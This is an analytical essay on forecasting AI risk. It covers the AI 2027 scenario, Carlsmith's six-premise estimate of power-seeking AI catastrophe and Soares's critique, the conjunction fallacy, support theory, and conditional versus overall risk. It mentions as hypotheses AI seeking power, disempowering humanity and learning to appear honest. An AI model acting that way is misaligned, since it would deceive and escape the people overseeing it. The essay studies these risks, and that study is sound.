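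The project acknowledged that the comparison was "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In a comment on the forum version of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team said it had written to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error.

### Why the most likely steps make an untypical path

A story can also become unrealistic because its author picks the most likely event at every step. In Lifland's example of an upheaval with a 3% chance each month, such an author would write two years with no upheaval. That is the most probable single history, at 48%. Each history with one upheaval in a particular month has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97²³, or about 1.5%. But there are 24 of these, and many more with two or more upheavals, so the histories with at least one upheaval have a combined probability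 of 52%.

The gap becomes much wider with more kinds of upheaval. Suppose there are five, such as a war or a financial crash, and each independently has a 3% chance of happening in any month. An uneventful two years is still more probable than any other single history, but its probability is now 0.97¹²⁰, or about 2.6%. On average, 3.6 upheavals happen in that time, so a typical history contains three or four, although nobody can say in advance which ones.

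An author could get a more typical story by drawing events at random according to their probabilities. But Lifland told AXRP that critics can then attack each invented upheaval, because that exact event probably won't happen.

The same problem affects estimates of how long things take. Suppose the path to superintelligence has three steps, and each independently takes one year (50% likely), two years (30%) or four years (20%). An author who gives every step its most likely length will write a three-year story, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. The most likely total is four years, and the median is six. Each step can take up to three years longer than its most likely length but can't take less, so adding up the most likely lengths gives too short a total. *AI 2027* did not calculate its date this way, but the bias could affect the spacing of events in any story written one period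 at a time.

### Carlsmith's six premises

An outcome with many steps is not necessarily improbable, even though probabilities shrink quickly as steps accumulate. The best-known dispute about this in AI risk concerns an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. In April 2021 he estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power in ways its developers did not intend. He defined an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

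Carlsmith considered AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans to achieve objectives, and understands what gaining power would allow it to do ("strategic AI" in the table). He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
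| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He thought the true figure was perhaps a percentage point or two higher, because some catastrophes would not fit all six premises. He warned against relying on the exact number. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%.

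### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that this way of estimating tends to give answers that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so a chance of about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

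Yudkowsky suspects that Silver imagined the later stages with the Trump of August 2015 in mind, rather than a Trump who had already succeeded four times. Silver also listed a stage that proved unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. Finally, people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Yudkowsky put the failure to update on earlier stages "first and foremost", as quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

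An invented example shows how large that first error can be. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak, and that his chance of passing each stage is 90% if he is strong and 40% if he is weak. Before the race starts, his chance of passing any one stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. Multiplying 50% by itself for six stages gives 1.6%. But the correct answer is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%, because a strong candidate is strong at every stage. If he passes the first four, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 72% rather than the 25% you would get by multiplying 50% by 50%.

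Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had also published a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5% again. But he had tried to keep his figures consistent between the versions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference.

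Soares put the three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. When he quickly estimated the six premises instead, he got 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy himself.

He also showed that the answer can depend on which outcome the forecaster divides into stages. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who cautiously gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% and multiplies them will put survival at 22.5% and catastrophe at 77.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival does not strictly require all three conditions. For example, people might succeed with less than 20 years to prepare.

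### When multiplying gives the right answer

If an outcome requires every stage in a scenario, multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the outcome's maximum probability. If the stages guarantee the outcome but it could also happen in other ways, the product is its minimum probability. Carlsmith's premises guarantee a catastrophe, because the last premise is the catastrophe itself, so his 5% is a minimum for the probability of catastrophe. The 22.5% in Soares's example is a maximum for the probability of survival only if survival requires all three conditions.

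Other routes do not seem to raise Carlsmith's figure by much. AI can hardly disempower humanity unless someone builds it and it does a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith could think of a few other routes, such as developers building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity or mishandling an alignment problem that was easy, but he doubted that these made up anywhere near half of the risk. Soares mainly had in mind accidental deployment, which would not raise the figure much either.

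Soares's point about correlation is stronger. Carlsmith told Soares he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to go on to take control. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%. Carlsmith thought some other premises were less closely connected, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. But a forecaster who is unsure whom to believe should still treat them as correlated, because if the early stages happen as Yudkowsky expects, that is some reason to trust him about the later ones.

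But correlation can't account for most of the gap between 5% and 77%, since doubling the number of stages lowered Soares's own estimate by only eight points. Carlsmith and Soares differed more in the probabilities they gave the individual premises. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gave 35% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and Soares gave it 95%. Carlsmith gave 20% to the claim that dangerous systems would then disempower humanity, and Soares again gave 95%. Soares said that a gap this wide implied substantial disagreement about AI, apart from any fault in the method.

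Carlsmith answered that some claims do consist of separate parts. Someone might predict that next New Year's Day lightning will strike a certain person while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Nothing connects these events, so it is correct to multiply their probabilities. A chief executive's detailed plan for a company is different, because the person predicting it can help make it happen. In the AI case, a forecaster can check each probability by imagining that all the earlier stages have just been reported in the news and asking whether they would still bet at those odds.

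### Many routes to one outcome

A more recent dispute shows how much a list of stages can leave out. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity could avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%. The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, but replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying when they should.

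Max Harms, a colleague of Soares, replied that a forecaster can call an estimate conditional without having updated far enough. He also showed that adding stages can raise a risk. If humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster gives it a 99% chance each year, the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Harms's most damaging point was about other routes to catastrophe, such as people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity. The blogger had separately put the risk from misuse at 8%. If the two risks do not overlap, the blogger's estimates add up to more than 10%, about four times his figure for misalignment alone.

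The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding up many routes to an outcome can also go wrong, because small overestimates accumulate. For example, if ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance and a forecaster gives each 5%, the total comes to 50% instead of 20%. The post notes that people rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that the outcome could happen in many ways, and leave the reader to assume that the total is high.

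Multiplying together the probabilities of the details in *AI 2027* shows that this exact story is very unlikely. AI could kill most people in other ways, so the calculation does not show that this outcome is unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team considered the deaths in the race ending "overdetermined" once everyone was deferring to misaligned AI, and that the biological weapon was just the mechanism it chose for the story. If he is right, a perfect defence against biological weapons would lower the risk in that ending very little. A critic would do better to question whether people would ever hand so much control to misaligned AI, since all of these routes to mass death depend on it.

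## Does a detailed story make people overrate its probability?

Adding a detail to a story can make it seem more probable, even though the detail can't raise its actual probability. Psychologists first showed this with stories a sentence or two long, and later work found related errors among experts on world politics. It is less clear how far these findings apply to a long scenario about AI, partly because imagining an outcome can also correct the opposite mistake of ignoring it.

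### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstrations in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in the following year. Half the students estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. Any flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

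Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group gave a 0.14% chance to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983, while another gave a 0.47% chance to both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the first to mean a suspension without an invasion. The post also asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

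Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the causal link between the two events produces the error. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. So they judge how likely relations would be to break down if Russia invaded Poland, arrive at a high figure, and don't lower it enough to account for how unlikely an invasion is. They start from P(D|S), where S is the invasion and D is the breakdown, when the question was about P(D and S). If this explanation is right, the conjunction fallacy is closely related to the mistake of reading a scenario's conditional risk as a forecast.

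Another of their experiments supports the explanation. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer is wrong, but 58% chose it. They then gave a new group the same two facts about two different men, so that one man's age had no bearing on whether the other had had a heart attack. Removing this connection cut the error rate to 29%, even though each fact was as probable as before.

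Adding a motive can have a similar effect. In a story about a businessman under police investigation, 23% of students thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely, and would not have come to mind unprompted.

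A good scenario writer supplies causes of this kind. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of a model gives OpenBrain a reason not to pause. Someone who had never considered such a theft might think a company is more likely to have a model stolen and then refuse to pause than to refuse to pause for any reason at all.

These people may have taken "probable" to mean something like "believable". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between bets, without mentioning probability. The bets were on repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63% chose to bet on the sequence red, green, red, red, red, green rather than on its first five colours alone, though the longer sequence cannot appear unless the shorter one does. When the researchers explained the correct reasoning for a similar pair of sequences, 76% of another 88 people accepted it. Most people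 can therefore follow the rule but fail to notice that it applies. Tversky and Kahneman add that a similar argument was much less effective when the problem concerned a woman's personality, so pointing out the rule may not help much with a vivid human story.

The two groups' averages cannot both be right, but the experiments don't show which one is wrong. The 3.1% for an earthquake and a flood may have been too high, or the 2.2% for floods in general may have been too low because the students who gave it forgot about earthquakes. Tversky and Kahneman describe the longer version as a reminder that an earthquake could cause a flood. The same story can therefore lead someone to overrate the particular events it describes but estimate the outcome better, because it mentions a cause they had overlooked.

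The size of the effect is also hard to apply to AI. Adding an invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, but raised it by only a third of a percentage point. For a reader who gives fast AI progress a 10% chance, tripling that estimate would raise it to 30%, a large change, while adding a third of a point would hardly matter.

### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky later worked with Derek Koehler on a more general account, support theory, which they published in 1994. Its main idea is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When someone compares a possibility A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

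s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory also holds that splitting A into specific cases tends to increase its support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

This is called unpacking. People think of reasons for each case, including some they would not have thought of when considering A as a whole.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives "an AI catastrophe" a support of 20 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 80, and so puts the risk at 20%. A questioner then asks about a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a war over AI, or something else. If these have supports of 12, 9, 8 and 6, the total is 35, and the person's estimate rises to 35/115, or about 30%, even though the question covers the same futures. If the questioner also splits up the ways people might avoid a catastrophe, and this raises the support on that side from 80 to 140, the estimate returns to 35/175, or 20%.

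The estimate therefore depends on which possibilities someone chooses to describe. A single detailed scenario is an extreme case, because it describes one path month by month and groups all the others under a label such as "something else happens". Support theory predicts that readers will give that group too little probability relative to the path they have just read.

Unpacking a possibility, as the questioner in the example does, means naming the cases that together make it up, so the correct probability stays the same. The author of a scenario instead adds conditions that must all hold, so the correct probability falls. People's estimates tend to rise in both situations.

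### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Describing an outcome can raise people's estimate of its probability even when the description adds no detail. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that merely specifying an outcome leads people to think it more likely, and that the effect is particularly strong if they first have to imagine or explain it. They cite Carroll's study of the 1976 American presidential election. People who imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than did people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Both groups were judging the same election, so the difference came from what they imagined and not from evidence about the voters.

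Koehler reviewed experiments of this type in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argued that the task makes them temporarily assume the possibility is true and judge how well it accounts for the evidence. They become more confident in it because they consider only that hypothesis, though the evidence often fits others too. Koehler thought any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true would raise their confidence in it. Three decades later, Tešić and Hahn wrote that research consistently finds that an explanation of an event raises confidence in that event. They also listed simplicity among the features that make an explanation easier to believe.

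Koehler's account fits stipulated scenarios well. An analyst who stipulates fast AI progress asks readers to assume that it happens and see what follows, which is what Koehler describes. A disclaimer that the scenario is not a prediction does not change this, because readers still have to assume the scenario to follow the reasoning. The disclaimer might help them discount their confidence afterwards, if they remember to.

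People who write a scenario may overrate its probability more than its readers do, because they spend far longer imagining it. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later during the months his team spent writing *AI 2027*, which imagines an early arrival, and this is some evidence against a large effect. But nobody knows how far his median would have moved if he had spent those months writing about the 2040s.

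### Experts and alternative histories

Experts might resist these effects in their own field, where they know more than students do. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about historical events whose outcomes are known.

Experts who believed strongly in general laws of history and preferred firm answers were more likely to deny that events they had already explained could easily have ended differently. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace may find it hard to accept that a crisis between nuclear powers nearly led to war. But many experts could surprise themselves when the researchers encouraged them to imagine where a particular what-if scenario would lead.

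The more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the greater the risk that they would assign too much probability to too many of them. Tetlock and Lebow therefore define good judgement as a balance between asking why things happened as they did and asking how they might have gone differently.

In its simplest form, support theory assumes that an outcome and its alternative each have a fixed level of support, so their probabilities add up to exactly one, whichever of them a question names. But if naming an outcome also raises its support, as the studies of imagination suggest, the answers to two separate questions can add up to more than one. Surveys about AI could therefore get a higher probability of fast progress by asking for it directly than by asking for the probability that progress will not be fast and subtracting that from one.

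AI forecasters can guard against this by estimating the chance of the fast scenario and then, as a separate question, the chance of all other outcomes combined. If the two figures add up to more than 100%, at least one is too high.

### Storylines without probabilities

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith used this kind of evidence to criticise the scenarios that energy and climate analysts rely on. These are usually a few detailed stories about the future, with no probabilities attached. Morgan restates the argument in his lecture slides, *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*. Analysts write several stories to broaden people's sense of what could happen, but he thinks the stories often narrow it. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome.

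A reader of the race ending in *AI 2027* who thinks only of biological weapons would overestimate that story's probability and underestimate the overall risk. So even if detail always made a story seem more likely, people who read such stories would not necessarily overestimate the overall risk.

In a handbook on forecasting, Larry Gregory recommended scenarios to practitioners because they can "enhance a person's or group's expectancies that an event will occur", which helps to win acceptance for a forecast. Morgan called this "very troubling (and almost certainly true)". A method that makes people more willing to accept a forecast, whether or not it is accurate, is useful for persuasion but gives them no reason to believe the forecast.

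Some scenario writers reply that their stories cannot have probabilities. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a set of workshop papers from Carnegie Mellon University's Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, where Morgan worked on these problems, accepts this in a narrow sense. An exact path for, say, electricity prices and sales over the next thirty years is a single line through a space of possibilities, so its probability is zero. But a region of that space does have a probability, and people need to know about regions when they make decisions.

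Morgan and Keith's alternative, which Morgan calls bounding analysis, starts from a quantity instead of a story. Analysts list every development that could make the quantity high and every development that could make it low. They have others criticise the lists, revise them several times, and then assign probabilities to ranges of values. Vanessa Schweizer used this method to analyse future American electricity demand. For AI, the quantity might be the year in which AI systems take over most AI research. Cheaper chips and better training methods could bring that year forward, while an electricity shortage, a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could delay it.

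Bounding analysis makes it harder to forget whole classes of possibility, but it has drawbacks. A long list of reasons for an early date is a form of unpacking, so it could make that date seem more likely unless the analysts list the reasons against it with equal care. Lists are also poor at showing how events affect one another, such as how the theft of a model makes a later pause harder to agree on. The *AI 2027* team discovered the weakness in its hopeful ending by working through such connections in order.

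The evidence behind Morgan and Keith's criticism is mostly indirect. Researchers have often asked people to give a range that should contain some unknown number 98% of the time. The true value should fall outside the range in only 2% of cases, but it fell outside in 5% to 50% of cases in the studies summarised by the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making. Energy forecasters were also overconfident. They published many forecasts of US energy use in 2000 between 1960 and 1980, and even those with fairly wide ranges missed the true figure. These results show that people are overconfident, but not that storylines made them so, since most of those people had not read any. The centre itself asked participants at its workshop whether Morgan and Keith's concerns about scenarios were overblown.

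Scenario planners, including Shell's team, have often tried to avoid the difficulty by asking whether a story is plausible instead of how probable it is. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, doubts that this is enough, because if participants take "plausible" to mean much the same as "probable", they will reject the unlikely futures the exercise was meant to make them consider.

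### When thinking in scenarios improves forecasts

The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training or about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability.

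They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Scenario training improved scores compared with no training, and probability training improved them more. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed a smaller group from the same year who had all answered more than 30 questions. They found that scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no real difference between the two.

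Scenario training helped most soon after a question opened. Among people who worked alone, those with the training averaged 0.41 on forecasts they made in a question's first week, against 0.44 for those without it (lower scores are better). Midway through a question's run, both groups averaged 0.40. This fits the idea that imagining different futures helps most before much news has arrived, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

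These results do not contradict the research on imagined outcomes, because the training did not consist of reading one detailed story. According to Mellers and colleagues, it taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities, and lay them out in decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change and to avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than one. The second error is one form of the danger of scenarios that Tetlock, who helped run both projects, had described among experts with Lebow.

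It is also unclear which part of the training helped. The researchers tested scenario training by itself only in the first year, and Chang and colleagues report that they then merged it with the probability module. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had learned they had used for each forecast. They did best when they cited comparison classes, meaning the record of similar past cases, with an average score of 0.17. When they cited "wildcards", such as accidents and other rare shocks, they averaged 0.40, slightly worse than the 0.37 when they cited no principle. Forecasters chose which principles to cite, and may have cited wildcards on harder questions, so the gap does not prove that thinking about rare shocks is useless. But it is a bad sign for AI forecasting, where close comparison classes are scarce and much of the argument is about unprecedented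 events.

Imagining a scenario is most clearly useful when people have not considered a possibility at all. According to the Carnegie Mellon workshop papers, nobody in 1900 could have forecast the economy of the later twentieth century without knowing about aircraft, penicillin, the transistor and computers. A story about electronic computers written then might have made readers too confident in the particular machines it described, but it would have drawn attention to something that other forecasts left out. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main tool for estimating probability.

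Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining scenarios with probability estimates, so that analysts first create several plausible futures and then judge how likely each is. This seems sensible, since the stories can suggest possibilities and the probabilities can keep any one story from dominating analysts' thinking. The evidence that stories make the probability estimates more accurate is weaker. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, found little evidence that scenarios reduce forecasters' biases, though they suggest this may be because past studies used abbreviated scenarios.

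### Applying the evidence to readers of *AI 2027*

These experiments used stories about floods, elections, diplomatic crises and other subjects with at least some historical record, and none used a scenario about AI. Most of the stories were a sentence or two long, whereas *AI 2027* takes hours to read and gives a cause for almost every event. Its length and causal detail could both make the effect stronger. Other factors could weaken it: its authors publish their own probabilities, and many readers already have firm opinions about AI. The story also has two endings, which may keep readers from treating either as settled, although both assume fast progress.

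A reader may also have had no view about AI taking over AI research before reading the scenario. If they then give it a 10% chance by 2031, that may be an improvement or an overreaction. Which it is depends on what the evidence supports, not on how much their view changed.

A fair test would assign people at random to read either *AI 2027*, or an equally long and well-written scenario in which progress is slow, or nothing about AI. All three groups would then estimate the chance that AI takes over AI research by 2031, and the chance that it does not. If each story raised readers' estimates for the kind of future it described, and the two groups' estimates for their own story's future added up to more than 100%, the detail would have distorted at least one group's view. Asking about the overall risk of catastrophe would show whether readers of one story forget other routes to it. The survey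 should also ask how dangerous fast progress would be if it happened, because *AI 2027* may give readers good reason to change their minds about that even if it gives them no new reason to expect fast progress.

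## Which conclusions fail outside the scenario?

A reader can judge a scenario's probability well and still draw a false conclusion from it. In *AI 2027*, a company has only months to deal with a misaligned AI. That time limit may follow from the scenario's assumptions and still be false if AGI arrives later, by another route, or after governments have acted. Such mistakes are hard to spot because the reasoning within the scenario can be valid.

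### Quoting a conditional risk as the overall risk

Anna, the imaginary forecaster from the earlier arithmetic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if progress is fast, 4% if it is slow, and 16.6% across all scenarios. A newspaper that reported "expert sees 40% chance of AI catastrophe" would more than double her overall estimate. Quoting only the 4% would understate it by a factor of four.

This mistake can also create an apparent disagreement. Boris accepts Anna's conditional risks but expects slower progress, so his overall risk estimate is 8.6%. Comparing her 40% with his 8.6% makes them seem far apart on how dangerous fast progress would be, even though they agree about that.

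For the same reason, policies look more effective than they are. Suppose a safety programme would halve the risk in the fast scenario, from 40% to 20%, and do nothing in the others. By Anna's figures, it would lower the overall risk by only five percentage points, from 16.6% to 11.6%.

Readers can easily forget that a conclusion is conditional, even when the author says so plainly. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on his blog, Windows on Theory. He asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and to consider why. He guesses that the cause would be a pile-up of lesser troubles, which he calls a "hot mess", rather than any single failure. Barak thinks it more likely than not that things will go very well, and his guess applies only if they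 go very badly. Quoted without that condition, it could be mistaken for a prediction that AI will end in a hot mess.

Asking what the risk would be if the scenario did not happen exposes the error. Anna's answer is 8.8%, because the middle and slow scenarios together make up 75% of her futures and contribute 6.6 points of risk (6.6 / 0.75 = 8.8). An analyst who has thought only about fast progress will have no answer, and in that case nobody should quote their 40% as a view about AI in general.

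### Assumptions that come bundled together

Assuming that AGI arrives in 2027 means making other assumptions too. If AGI arrives that soon, today's leading companies probably build it, probably with something like today's training methods, and governments have had little time to pass new laws. Any conclusion about the scenario may depend on one of these features rather than on the date.

The scenario also bundles assumptions about speed. Early arrival and a fast takeoff seem to go together, since both would follow if AI research turned out to be easy to automate. But AI could also improve more abruptly if it arrives later, because the world will own more chips by the time somebody finds the right methods. So an analyst who assumes early arrival and then describes a fast takeoff has made two assumptions and needs to defend each.

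Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three paths to AGI and shows how much can depend on which one is taken. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly, so institutions are still much like today's when AGI arrives. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents first drive growth across many industries. Research of every kind speeds up, though it still needs people. Many workers lose their jobs, society learns by trial and error how to handle agents of roughly human ability, and the intelligence explosion comes later. On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate with one another.

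These paths call for different preparations. If the explosion will be silent, Forethought would prioritise automating safety research, and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown, and leave most other problems to a world that already has superintelligence. If the economy will change first, Forethought suggests working on legal and technical rules for human-level agents and on keeping power balanced between groups of people. By the time AGI arrives on that path, AI will be a much bigger political issue and different people may be in charge, so a plan that relies on today's officials could be useless. If AI will improve people's judgement first, ambitious international coordination may become feasible, as long as the same systems do not mislead everyone who relies on them.

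According to Forethought, anyone who concentrates only on AGI is relying on either something close to the silent path or the same measures suiting all the paths. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. This suspicion has some support, since Karnofsky gave ease of thinking as a reason for nearcasting. Forethought also argues that today's systems seem close to the kind that could transform parts of society, and that technology seldom advances in large jumps. However, it gives no probabilities for the paths, and past technologies did not do the research that improved them. The essay makes a good case that priorities depend on the path, but a weaker one about which path to expect.

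An analyst can separate the bundled assumptions by changing one at a time. The table lists four conclusions that someone might draw from a fast scenario set in 2027, and whether each would still hold if the same three-month takeoff happened in 2045.

| Conclusion | Assumption it depends on | Does it hold in 2045? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have only weeks to study each new system | Fast takeoff | Yes |
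| Today's leading companies make the main decisions | Early arrival | Probably not |
| AI learns to look honest because people reward answers that look honest | Today's training methods | Only if developers still train AI this way |
| Superintelligence appears while laws and factories are as they are now | AI transforms research before it transforms the economy | Not if AI has spent years changing the economy |

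Climate modellers call such variants "delta scenarios". In *Scenarios, schmenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) lists them among the many scenarios that researchers would like to run but lack the computing power for. Written stories about AI don't need that computing power. Rewriting one in full for each changed assumption would still take a lot of work, but a table like this one can be made in an afternoon.

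### AGI that is late because it is hard, and AGI that is late because someone stopped it

Anna gives the fast scenario a 40% risk and the slow scenario 4%. In the slow scenario, AGI comes late without governments delaying it, probably because it is hard to build. That difficulty may itself make the world safer, since AI would improve gradually and give people years of experience with weaker systems. A government that halted research would not make AGI any harder to build, so Anna's figures don't show that delaying AGI until 2045 would cut the risk from 40% to 4%.

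An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal probability. If nobody interferes, it arrives early in the easy case and late in the hard case.

| | Risk if AGI is easy to build | Risk if AGI is hard to build | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 40% (arrives early) | 4% (arrives late) | 22% |
| Halt until 2045 | 25% (arrives late) | 4% (arrives late) | 14.5% |

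If nobody interferes and AGI nonetheless turns out to be late, the risk is 4%. If a government makes AGI late, the risk is 14.5%. Statisticians mark the difference with the word "do". Where D is a catastrophe and h stands for how hard AGI is to build,

P(D|late) = sum over h of P(h|late) × P(D|late, h),

P(D|do(late)) = sum over h of P(h) × P(D|late, h).

A forecaster who learns that AGI is late can infer that it is probably hard to build, so the first formula uses the probability of each difficulty given late arrival. Forcing AGI to be late provides no evidence about difficulty, so the second formula keeps the original 50%. In this example the halt lowers the overall risk by 7.5 points, but a reader who expected it to bring the risk down to 4% would have expected an 18-point reduction.

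The 25% in the table is the figure that matters for policy, and studying the slow scenario can't establish it. It could be higher than 40%, because AI may improve very abruptly once research resumes if companies keep making chips during the halt. Suppose a one-year halt shortens the final stretch before AGI by six months, and safety research is twice as productive in that stretch because researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. The halt then produces no net gain in safety research. But the figure could be lower than 4%. In *AI 2040*, governments use their ten-year delay to inspect data centres and work on alignment, whereas in a world where AGI is merely hard, nobody has committed to using the extra time in any particular way.

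The effects of a halt also depend on what it covers. Windows on Theory lists six activities that "pausing AI" might stop, from training larger models to serving existing ones, and Barak describes several side effects that would not arise if AGI were simply hard to build. If governments stop new models but let companies keep selling old ones, the companies may compete even more fiercely for customers before the halt ends. Countries may race to get as close as they can to a treaty's limit. Inspectors would struggle to tell alignment research from research that makes AI more capable, and developers might disguise training as ordinary use. A halt could also protect the companies already in the lead, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that had already tested a bomb.

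Barak finds it a persuasive argument for a pause that safety research needs time to catch up, and he wants a verified pause to remain an option. He is less sure that society would use the time to adapt, because governments responded quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI may be more like climate change.

An analyst can catch this error by listing whatever made the late world safer and checking which items the policy would reproduce. A halt could provide extra years for safety research, but it wouldn't make takeoff slow. If it also stopped companies from releasing new systems, it wouldn't provide years of experience with them either.

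### Measures that prevent one disaster and worsen another

Barak considers several bad outcomes mainly because a measure against one can make another more likely. He groups them into overlapping categories: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and the hot mess. Preventing some of these seems to call for tighter control, such as limiting the best models to governments and trusted users, or restricting models that anyone can download. Preventing concentrated power seems to call instead for wide access to AI and more openness about how companies and governments use it.

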